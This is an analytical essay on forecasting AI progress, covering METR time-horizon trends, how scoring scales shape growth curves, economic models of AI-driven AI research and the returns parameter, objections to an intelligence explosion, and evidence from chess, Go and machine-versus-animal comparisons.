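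The evidence since then mostly points against a slowdown, at least on tasks with clear answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next set of results, with much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities were still improving exponentially more than five months after the supposed inflection point. If reasoning ability had been doubling every four months before the slowdown took effect, it should by then have been less than a third of what the old trend predicted. Given how wide METR's margins of error have been, a gap of that size should be only just visible.

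### Whether growth needs new breakthroughs

Ge and his colleagues make an argument that is stronger than the evidence from either of their curves. If each method of improving AI levels off, anyone who extrapolates exponential growth is assuming that researchers will keep finding new methods. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* says that breakthroughs have been common in the past decade but are not guaranteed to continue. A later version for a machine-learning conference, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), still argues that the inflection point has passed, and says its purpose is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

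The paper achieves that narrower purpose, and the history of other technologies supports it. Jets kept the airspeed record rising after propeller aircraft had reached their limit, but nobody could have predicted that from the record alone.

The claim does not forecast anything until somebody says how often breakthroughs happen. A supporter of the model can count a plateau as confirmation, but can also explain continued improvement by adding a third S-curve and calling whatever caused it a breakthrough. The researchers say that answering that question requires knowledge of the field, and they leave it to others.

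People who expect growth to continue answer that companies have not yet had to search very hard for new methods. As long as enlarging existing systems keeps producing gains, it makes sense to spend most of the money on that. If the gains stopped, several of the richest companies in the world would start looking for a replacement at the same time. One candidate is a system that keeps learning from experience after its release, unlike present language models, which stop learning before release. These incentives make a search likely but don't guarantee that it will succeed. Physicists had strong incentives to look for better superconductors after the breakthrough of 1987, but the rapid gains ended within a few years, and the next breakthrough did not come until about 2015.

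Limits on spending could also slow progress. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct results, made up a large share of spending on computing. Further increases would then add much more to the total. A company that spends 1 per cent of its computing budget on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold and raise its total by only 9 per cent. If it already spends half, a tenfold increase makes the total five and a half times as large.

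This forecast is better than a fitted curve in one respect, because it rests on a cause that other people can check. But it predicts slower growth, not a plateau. A working month is about 167 hours, roughly ten times Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon. If the horizon grew tenfold a year, it would reach a working month in about a year. At threefold a year, it would take a little over two years.

### How the scale changes the curve

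Much of the argument about whether AI is growing exponentially depends on the choice of scale. Any test with a maximum score of 100 per cent will produce an S-curve if the models keep improving. Suppose that the odds of a correct answer triple every year, starting from 1 to 27:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% |

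The odds improve at the same rate every year, but the score seems to take off and then level off. Anyone who looked only at the last three years would see a plateau.

AI tests saturate quickly. According to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress*, models had beaten people on a test of reading comprehension by 2018, when they were still useless for most practical tasks. METR's suite was meant to last longer, but Cotra described it as nearly saturated in March 2026, a year after METR introduced it. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, objects that this is true only if completing a task half the time counts as success. He wrote that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement if the standard is 80 or 95 per cent.

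Researchers can get around the maximum score on any one test by combining several. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, puts many tests of different difficulty on one scale, so the harder tests can measure progress once models master the easier ones. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points on the index corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon at 80 per cent success. The same progress therefore appears as a straight line on Epoch's index, an exponential on METR's scale and an S-curve on a test marked out of 100.

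Ord's example of chess ratings works the same way. A gain of 400 Elo points multiplies a program's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so steady growth in its rating is exponential growth in its odds. Deciding which of the two is the real curve would be an odd way to predict the future of chess programs.

A doubling of the time horizon represents more progress at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test this, and found that tasks that take people about 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

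This weakens METR's figure of 89 days a little, because the models of 2024 were crossing the easy stretch of the scale. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that stretch in February 2025, at 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling about every 113 days. So the easy stretch doesn't fully explain the faster pace, although two estimates with wide margins of error can't establish that pace exactly.

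On other measures, progress in 2026 looks less dramatic. Marcus noted in May that Mythos Preview, which had caused alarm on METR's graph, was close to the existing trend on Epoch's index. Zvi Mowshowitz later accepted, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but he argued that the acceleration becomes clear once Anthropic's unreleased models are added.

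METR had access to those and concluded that, on an internal index similar to Epoch's, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3. The discussion of self-improvement models covers how much of this comes from AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check the figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that the finding covers only the kinds of task that are easy to measure.

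### What the tests leave out

Sceptics' best objection is the one about easily measured tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists the ways in which METR's tasks differ from real work, most of which METR had already pointed out. A computer can score every task, which rules out most work that calls for judgement. The model never has to deal with other agents. It seldom has to work with limited resources, and mistakes along the way seldom set it back much. Witkin also thinks METR timed too few people, and that they were too much like its own staff.

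These differences affect the trend if progress is faster on tasks that a computer can mark, but not if they make every model look better by the same factor. There is good reason to expect faster progress on such tasks, because reinforcement learning requires a way to tell whether an answer is right. This is easy in programming and mathematics, where software can check the result, but hard when success takes months to become clear or when experts disagree about it.

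METR's update of November 2026 included some tasks of the harder kind. In one, models had to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America, METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results show a weakness, but they come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether models had stopped improving at either task.

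Some evidence now comes from real work as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, succeeded at the company's research tasks.

| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This does not look like levelling off, but the rate of progress depends on how reliable the agent has to be, because success rates rose much more on long tasks than on short ones. METR's formula converts the figures into rough time horizons, taking about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range. The length of task that an agent completes half the time rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The length that it completes 80 per cent of the time rose only from about 13 minutes to 16.

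The calculation is crude. It fits a curve to two points and extends it far below two hours, and the mix of tasks researchers gave agents may have changed over the period. But Naam, a writer on technology, also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI at 80 per cent success, and about 9 minutes for Google, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Forecasts that combine Epoch's index with METR's trend give task lengths 33 and 41 times as great. Naam concludes that the famous graphs are badly misleading about real work and that the gap is growing.

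Part of that gap has a known explanation. METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, but someone who already knows the particular system can be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR counts as three hours may take the engineer who would actually do it only twenty minutes. That still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

On METR's own tasks, too, the length of task a model can handle depends heavily on the success rate required. In Naam's copy of the graph, Mythos Preview succeeds 80 per cent of the time on 4-hour tasks and 50 per cent of the time on 16-hour tasks. If the same curve continued, it would reach 95 per cent on tasks of about 50 minutes and 99 per cent on tasks of about 10 minutes. Marcus is right that an employer who needs work to be correct nearly every time should not plan around the 16-hour figure. But his objection is about the current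 length of the horizon, not its growth, and Witkin reports that the 80 per cent horizon in METR's data has been rising at a similar rate to the 50 per cent one. Results on OpenAI's tasks do suggest that reliability may be improving more slowly.

The type of work matters as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring the training of a new model, 35 per cent at launching it, and 25 per cent at writing the software that runs finished models. An average over these tasks would hide a plateau in any one of them, or a sudden improvement that made agents good enough to use for it.

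### How the forecasters did

Few forecasts of AI progress are precise enough to score, and those that are have proved both too high and too low. On 14 January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, made a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be below about 40. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she had raised her forecast in case the faster pace was real. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. An informal poll of about a dozen METR staff gave an average probability of 68 per cent that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29 per cent that it would pass 32. In May, METR estimated Mythos's horizon at 16 hours or more.

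The 32-hour figure is harder to judge. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best models available in November could manage tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd based the estimate on Anthropic's internal index rather than on tests with tasks of that length.

Forecasters who expected runaway growth also did badly. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI can complete tasks by late 2026 that take people months, on a scale like METR's. Even by Todd's estimate, the best models could only complete tasks that take people about a quarter of a working month. The project has since revised its forecasts.

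So far, the plain exponential has done better than either the early plateau or the steepest scenario, and when it was wrong, it was usually too low. But these forecasts cover less than two years and are mostly about software. The curve with a ceiling at three and a half hours failed within weeks, but the data would not yet rule out a ceiling at a few hundred hours, because at 16 hours such a curve would still be within a few per cent of an exponential.

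## Models of AI that improves AI

People who expect AI progress to differ from that of cars and aircraft mainly argue that a better AI system might help design the next one. If AI systems did the engineering, each improvement would also add to the workforce looking for further improvements.

One objection is that improving chips has become harder even though computers have long helped to design them. Thorstad cites Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. To keep Moore's law going, chip makers had to increase their research effort about eighteen-fold over that period, or roughly 7 per cent a year.

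The same figures also support a more hopeful reading. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over that period, while research effort doubled only about four times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of the transistor count. If each doubling of the transistor count had also doubled the research effort, chips would have improved faster and faster. They didn't, because computers did only part of the work, and chip makers still had to hire the extra engineers and pay for the factories.

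So the history of chips doesn't settle how much AI research AI systems can do or how quickly that research gets harder.

### The standard growth model

Most recent models of the problem start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives it as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

For AI, A usually stands for software efficiency, meaning how much useful work a program gets out of a given amount of computing power. The other symbols are:

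- L, the amount of research labour, and δ, a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- λ, which allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is ½, they go only 1.41 times as fast, because they repeat one another's work.
- β, which determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a team of fixed size would improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

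If the number of human researchers is fixed and β is above 0, percentage growth slows. In this model, steady exponential progress requires a growing number of researchers.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that they run on a fixed amount of computing power, C. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Labour is then L = CA, and the equation becomes

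dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

Dividing by A gives a percentage growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, the extra labour outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, so growth accelerates and efficiency reaches infinity in a finite time. If λ is smaller than β, efficiency keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. If they are equal, growth is exponential.

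The *returns parameter* r measures this balance. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and it equals λ/β. To see why, suppose the number of human researchers grows at a steady rate n and efficiency at a steady rate g. Efficiency growth stays steady only if the extra labour exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, so λn = βg, and g/n = λ/β.

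Progress driven by AI research accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both quantities pass 1 exactly when λ passes β, but their values aren't directly comparable. If no effort is duplicated, an r of 1.2 as defined here corresponds to an exponent of 1.17, and an r of 0.8 to an exponent of 0.75.

If we again assume that no effort is duplicated, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

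| r | Each doubling takes | Thousandfold gain after | Millionfold gain after | Infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long as the last | 38 months | 50 months | 55 months |
| 1 | as long as the last | 60 months | 120 months | never |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long as the last | 12 years | 82 years | never |

Small differences in r greatly affect later progress but are hard to see at the start. The first three doublings take 16 months if r is 1.2 and 22 months if it is 0.8.

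Duplicated effort weakens the acceleration but doesn't change the threshold. If λ is ½ and r is still 1.2, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last, and the model reaches infinity after 107 months instead of 55.

### Estimates of r

The best-known estimates of r are in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. Eth and Davidson asked what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Since no such system existed, they estimated r from human research by comparing how fast software had become more efficient with how fast research effort had grown. Most of their figures came from Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field.

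| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a kind of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these, but its range of 0.8 to 2.4 spans the threshold. The last row is the roughest estimate, comparing a median improvement in algorithms of 28 per cent a year with growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson also report a preliminary finding by Epoch that r for language models is at least as high as for image recognition.

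They then adjust the estimates for what the data leave out. Better ways of using a trained model multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities, as opposed to doing the same things more efficiently, might raise it by another factor of two. Their best guess is then between 1 and 4, which they halve to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware was growing in all the historical data and would be fixed in their scenario.

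Each doubling would take 0.71 times as long as the last at the top of that range, and twice as long at the bottom. Eth and Davidson think acceleration is at least fairly likely, but this conclusion depends heavily on the upward adjustments, which are mostly based on judgement. Applying only the reduction for fixed hardware to the image recognition estimate gives an r of 0.7.

The most serious weakness in the data is that hardware was growing too. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so some of the progress credited to people may have come from having more chips. Suppose software efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles and the computing power for experiments triples. Counting researchers alone gives an r of log 3/log 2, or about 1.6. If researchers and computing power matter equally, total effort grows by a factor of √(2 × 3), or about 2.4, and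 r is about 1.2.

An r of 1.2 still suggests acceleration, but progress fades if the number of chips is fixed. Doubling the number of AI researchers then multiplies total effort by only √2, because the number of experiments stays the same. This halves the effective r to 0.6.

Eth and Davidson's main reply is that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. If a training method needs half as much computing power, researchers can run twice as many. In the example, total effort would then double after all, and r would return to 1.2. This reply fails if small experiments aren't informative and researchers can learn what they need only from models near the size of the largest ones, because training those models would still use all the available chips.

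There is some evidence for each possibility. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But by one estimate, OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments, which suggests that experiments are hard to do without. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a study of how well researchers can substitute for computing power was inconclusive.

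Hardware would probably not stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better AI brings in revenue, which can pay for more chips, and that this second loop can support acceleration even when the software loop is too weak to do so alone. The hardware loop is slower because it requires building chips and power stations.

A high r also can't last forever. Software can only do so much on given hardware, and at that limit further effort achieves nothing, so r is 0. An explosion would therefore end at some point, and how much software improved during it would depend on how far the limit was above the first fully automated systems.

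Even if self-improvement faded, progress could be fast for a while, because automation would begin with a jump in research labour. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips used to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, and expected the number to reach millions within a few years. The first systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people. They would need less computation as software improved.

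Suppose the jump shortens the first doubling to a month. With an r of 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency would still rise about thirtyfold in the first ten months. With an r of 3, they would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and efficiency in the model would become infinite in under three months. The two cases differ greatly after a year, but the first few months of either would probably seem sudden to people living through them.

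### How long each round takes

The equations so far assume that an improvement speeds up research as soon as somebody finds it. But people or AI systems have to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. He compares the process to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. With AI, each step may last months.

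This delay matters because a process with a fixed generation time can never reach infinity at a finite date. Only a finite number of rounds fit in before that date, and each adds a finite amount. Take the equation dA/dt = A², which gives singular growth, and turn it into a process where each round adds A² to A:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 1 | 2 | 6 | 42 | 1,806 | 3,263,442 |

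If each round takes six months, ability passes three million after two and a half years, but it is finite at every date.

Ord's theorem states exactly when growth in steps is singular. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of the rounds. Growth is singular if and only if both of these hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

The first condition lets infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and the second ensures that their gains add up without limit. Singular growth requires both. If the rounds last 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, their total length is infinite, so growth isn't singular however large the gains are. If the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, the total is finite, and adding the same small amount each time is enough for singular growth. The generation time therefore has to shrink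 towards zero fast enough to keep the total finite.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the research behind Moore's law, and the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years.

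Chip factories can't produce a new generation of chips in a few seconds, so each doubling must take some minimum time. The next table shows what happens if no doubling can take less than three months.

| Gain in speed | No minimum | Minimum of 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | year 3 | year 3 |
| 8-fold | year 3.5 | year 3.5 |
| 16-fold | year 3.75 | year 3.75 |
| 32-fold | year 3.875 | year 4 |
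| Millionfold | two minutes before the end of year 4 | year 7.75 |

With the minimum, speed has grown 32-fold by year 4 instead of becoming infinite, and it then grows 16-fold a year. It still reaches a millionfold gain less than four years later than it would without the minimum.

Ord thinks it very likely that each round of AI improvement will need some minimum amount of time. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but it improves only a small part of the system. Training a new model takes months, and developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If software became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could train a model ten times as large in a third of the time, which would cut a two-month training run to about 20 days. But nobody expects such gains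 to reduce training time to zero.

He suggests that an explosion might therefore go through four phases:

1. Human researchers drive exponential growth at roughly the present pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time shrinks, so the growth rate climbs. This phase is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but much faster.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off along an S-curve.

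In this account an intelligence explosion and a plateau are parts of the same curve.

The tenfold speed-up that Ord warns about, described earlier, would not require the second phase to last long. He gives several reasons why even this speed-up would be dangerous. AI companies would probably speed up work on abilities more than work on safety. Each new model would be a larger step from the last, so people would learn less from the mistakes of intermediate models. A company a few months ahead of its rivals would also have a much bigger lead in ability, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

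### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad has made the fullest case against an explosion. His main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. For example, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because replacing human researchers doesn't make the remaining ideas easier to find.

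Research does get harder as discoveries accumulate, and the standard model already includes this as β. But in the model, each discovery also increases the research effort available for the next. The outcome depends on which effect is faster, so evidence that research gets harder isn't enough to show that progress would fade. Drug research shows how steeply research productivity can decline in a field where each discovery does little to speed up the next. Thorstad's objection is stronger as a warning about extrapolation, because even if r is above 1 today, it could fall below 1 long before AI became orders of magnitude more capable.

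Thorstad uses the chip figures to criticize Nick Bostrom, who wrote that AI's rate of improvement equals the design effort divided by the difficulty of the problem. To get singular growth, Bostrom assumed that the problem gets easier as AI gets more intelligent. He supported this by imagining a system that doubled in capacity every 18 months, in line with Moore's law, under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort on chips had risen eighteen-fold.

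In the terms used here, Bostrom set β to 0. But eighteen-fold growth in effort implies an r of about 5, which corresponds to a β of about 0.2 if nobody duplicates work. Growth would still be singular if chips did all the research. Thorstad's correction is sound, but it would affect when the explosion happens more than the shape of the curve.

His second answer is harder to rebut. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein shape prediction.

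Part of this difficulty depends on the scale, as the discussion of Elo ratings showed. The standard model also avoids some of it, because it doesn't require AI to become more intelligent, only cheaper to run in large numbers. But as Ord acknowledges, the model then describes an explosion of labour or efficiency rather than intelligence. Even a very large number of AI researchers might be unable to do something that none of them could do alone. Ord adds that even unlimited computing power might not make present methods work well where nobody has a clear way to score the answers. Thorstad therefore has good reason to ask how growth in efficiency would lead to intelligence far beyond ours.

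He also argues that a single bottleneck can limit the speed of the whole process. If nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm become instantaneous and the rest don't change, the algorithm runs only ten times as fast. The same applies to research, although people could move to the steps that AI could not do. But Ord considers a tenfold speed-up dangerous, so a bottleneck of this size would rule out the hypothesis Thorstad is attacking while leaving most of the practical worry in place.

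He also raises physical limits as an objection, which affect hardware most directly. Transistors are approaching the size of atoms, chips overheat, and new factories cost billions. A software explosion could start despite these limits because it would not need better chips, but physics must eventually cap what software can do with a given chip.

Thorstad's remaining point concerns the burden of proof. The philosopher David Chalmers, who also defends the hypothesis, considered machines as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that small differences in design ability can have large effects, since Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the start of computing, when easy discoveries remained. It is weak evidence about whether gains would continue through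 many rounds of self-improvement.

That verdict on Chalmers's argument seems right. The claim that AI will make AI research several times faster needs much less evidence than Chalmers's claim, and by 2026 researchers had begun to collect such evidence.

### How much AI helps with AI research now

Cunningham and colleagues adapt the standard model to the present situation, in which AI does only part of the research. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff, chips and data. In their model it would if

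r × a × b > 1,

where b is how strongly AI's abilities respond to more efficient software, and a is how strongly research effort responds to those abilities. In Eth and Davidson's scenario of full automation, a × b is 1, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. The condition is then simply that r is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. On their figures, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They put r at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. Acceleration would then sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point since coding agents launched is 9 per cent.

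By Naam's rule, five points on the index correspond to a doubling of the time horizon. Each doubling would have to make research about twice as productive (15 per cent a point), but it makes research only about one and a half times as productive (9 per cent a point).

A loop below the threshold still amplifies progress. With the figures above, r × a × b is about 0.6. If companies doubled their research staff and chips only once, software efficiency in this model would rise about fivefold before growth faded, compared with twofold if AI gave no help.

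However, the result is very sensitive to the growth rates. Published estimates of the yearly improvement in software efficiency range from about 3-fold to 10-fold, partly because they count different kinds of improvement.

| Software efficiency per year | Research effort per year | r | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 3 | × 3 | 1.0 | 15% |
| × 10 | × 3 | 2.1 | 7% |
| × 3 | × 5 | 0.7 | 23% |

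Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9 per cent would already be enough in the second row. The third row is only an illustration, but research effort may well be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They list several reasons why an acceleration might fade but find none of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. According to the paper, the gain per point has been increasing recently.

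The 9 per cent figure also depends on engineers' own estimates of their productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's figure for its own staff using Claude Mythos Preview was about 4 times. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research.

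Even if the fourfold estimate of staff productivity gains is accurate, research would speed up by less than that. One estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model, and most of the rest is spent on computing. If that share reflects how much staff contribute, making them four times as productive raises total research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Doubling their productivity raises it by a factor of about 1.3.

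METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. These figures suggest that AI's help with research could explain a good part of that speedup, but probably not all of it, because software is only one source of progress and companies were also adding chips. If engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, it explains less of the speedup.

AI's help is also uneven. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. In one study, reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with human ones, while another study found weaknesses in AI's judgement and execution. OpenAI's agents also have uneven success rates.

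If AI can improve only some parts of AI development, progress could speed up briefly and then stall. Suppose a training process has two stages that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage came to need almost no computing power, the other would still need as much as before, so efficiency could at most double. Progress might then stop until AI learned to improve the other stage.

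Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that friction of this kind will make progress look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight, because adding more agents and computing power to a problem brings more waste and repetition. In the standard model, linear growth in efficiency would need an r of ½ or less, which is at or below the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range. The essay still predicts momentous and socially destabilising changes within a few years.

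Progress could also accelerate only on the tasks that improve AI, many of which a computer can score, while AI's usefulness elsewhere keeps growing at the old pace. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating the abilities that feed back into research from those that matter to the wider economy. In their model, only the first kind affects whether software progress accelerates. AI could then improve itself very quickly for some time, and the research might level off, before most employers noticed much difference.

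## How high the ceiling could be

How far AI could improve itself depends on how far the systems that start the process are from the limits of what is possible. Many people who expect AI to level off soon assume that human ability is at or near those limits. This is true of some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, which a child can learn to play perfectly, so that even the most intelligent machine could only draw. But machines have already caught up with people at harder tasks, and with animals at physical ones, so there is some evidence about what happens afterwards.

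### Chess and Go

Chess programs entered the range of human ability by 1957 at the latest, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. Forty years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. AI Impacts cautions that one match did not prove Deep Blue the stronger player overall. Computers were clearly the stronger players by 2006, when a program running on a PC beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, without losing a game.

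Chess programs kept improving after that. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014, while the best programs are rated about 3,600 on computer rating lists. The two scales match only roughly, because the programs earn their ratings against one another. If the ratings were directly comparable, the best programs would be about as far above Carlsen at his peak as he was above a strong amateur, and he would score one or two points in a hundred games against them.

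*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports that Go programs took over thirty years to get from beginner to superhuman level, which they reached in 2017. In May of that year DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had started by studying human games, beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. In October DeepMind revealed a version that had learned only by playing against itself, and it beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, according to AI Impacts. By the Elo formula that is a lead of about 360 points, roughly Carlsen's lead over an ordinary chess grandmaster. Human play was therefore not a ceiling for programs that learned without it.

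Chess programs may now be close to a ceiling of a different kind. The best ones draw most of their games with each other from the normal starting position, so organisers of computer tournaments make them start from lopsided positions to reduce the number of draws. Many experts think that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. If they are right, the game itself limits how much better a program can score, however much better it plays. Nobody is likely to find out for certain whether they are. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, points out that provably perfect chess would take a search too large even for very advanced computers, but that a program can play extremely well without such a search.

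Superhuman play can also have flaws. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by using a weakness that another computer program had found.

Human level was therefore not a natural stopping place in either game. The time programs took to cross the human range also varied. Programs that classify photographs took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, according to AI Impacts (2020).

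Games are unusually favourable to machines, though. The rules are exact, the result is clear, and a program can practise millions of times in the same environment it will compete in. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* contrasts this with robots, which often fail in real rooms after learning in simulated ones. Programming and mathematics share some of the advantages of games, because software can check the answers. Running a hospital has almost none of them. Chess and Go are good evidence that the human brain is far from the best possible at some tasks people find hard, but much weaker evidence that engineers can build AI that outperforms us at tasks where success can't be judged quickly.

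### Machines and animals

Machines easily beat animals on speed, but on energy the comparison often goes the other way. The animal speeds below are approximate.

| Measure | Animal | Machine | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on land | Horse, 70 km/h | ThrustSSC, 1,228 km/h | Machine, about 18 times |
| Speed in level flight | Swift, 110 km/h | SR-71, 3,530 km/h | Machine, about 32 times |
| Weight carried times distance flown, per joule | Albatross, 1.4–3.0 kg·m | Boeing 747-400, 0.39–0.83 kg·m | Animal, 2 to 8 times |
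| Distance flown per kilojoule | Monarch butterfly, 100–600 km | Model aeroplane, 32 m | Animal, 3,000 to 20,000 times |

The energy figures come from AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), which compares nine flying machines with two animals. The weight in the third row includes the flyer's own body. The model aeroplane crossed the Atlantic on about a gallon of fuel. *Flights of wonder*, a blog post about the results, estimates that a monarch butterfly can fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry, not counting any energy it gets from the wind.

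Cars and horses are closer in efficiency. A horse uses roughly 2 joules to move each kilogram of its body one metre. A 1,500-kilogram car that burns 6 litres of petrol per 100 kilometres uses about 1.3 joules per kilogram per metre. But a 500-kilogram horse weighs a third as much as the car, so it goes about twice as far on the same energy.

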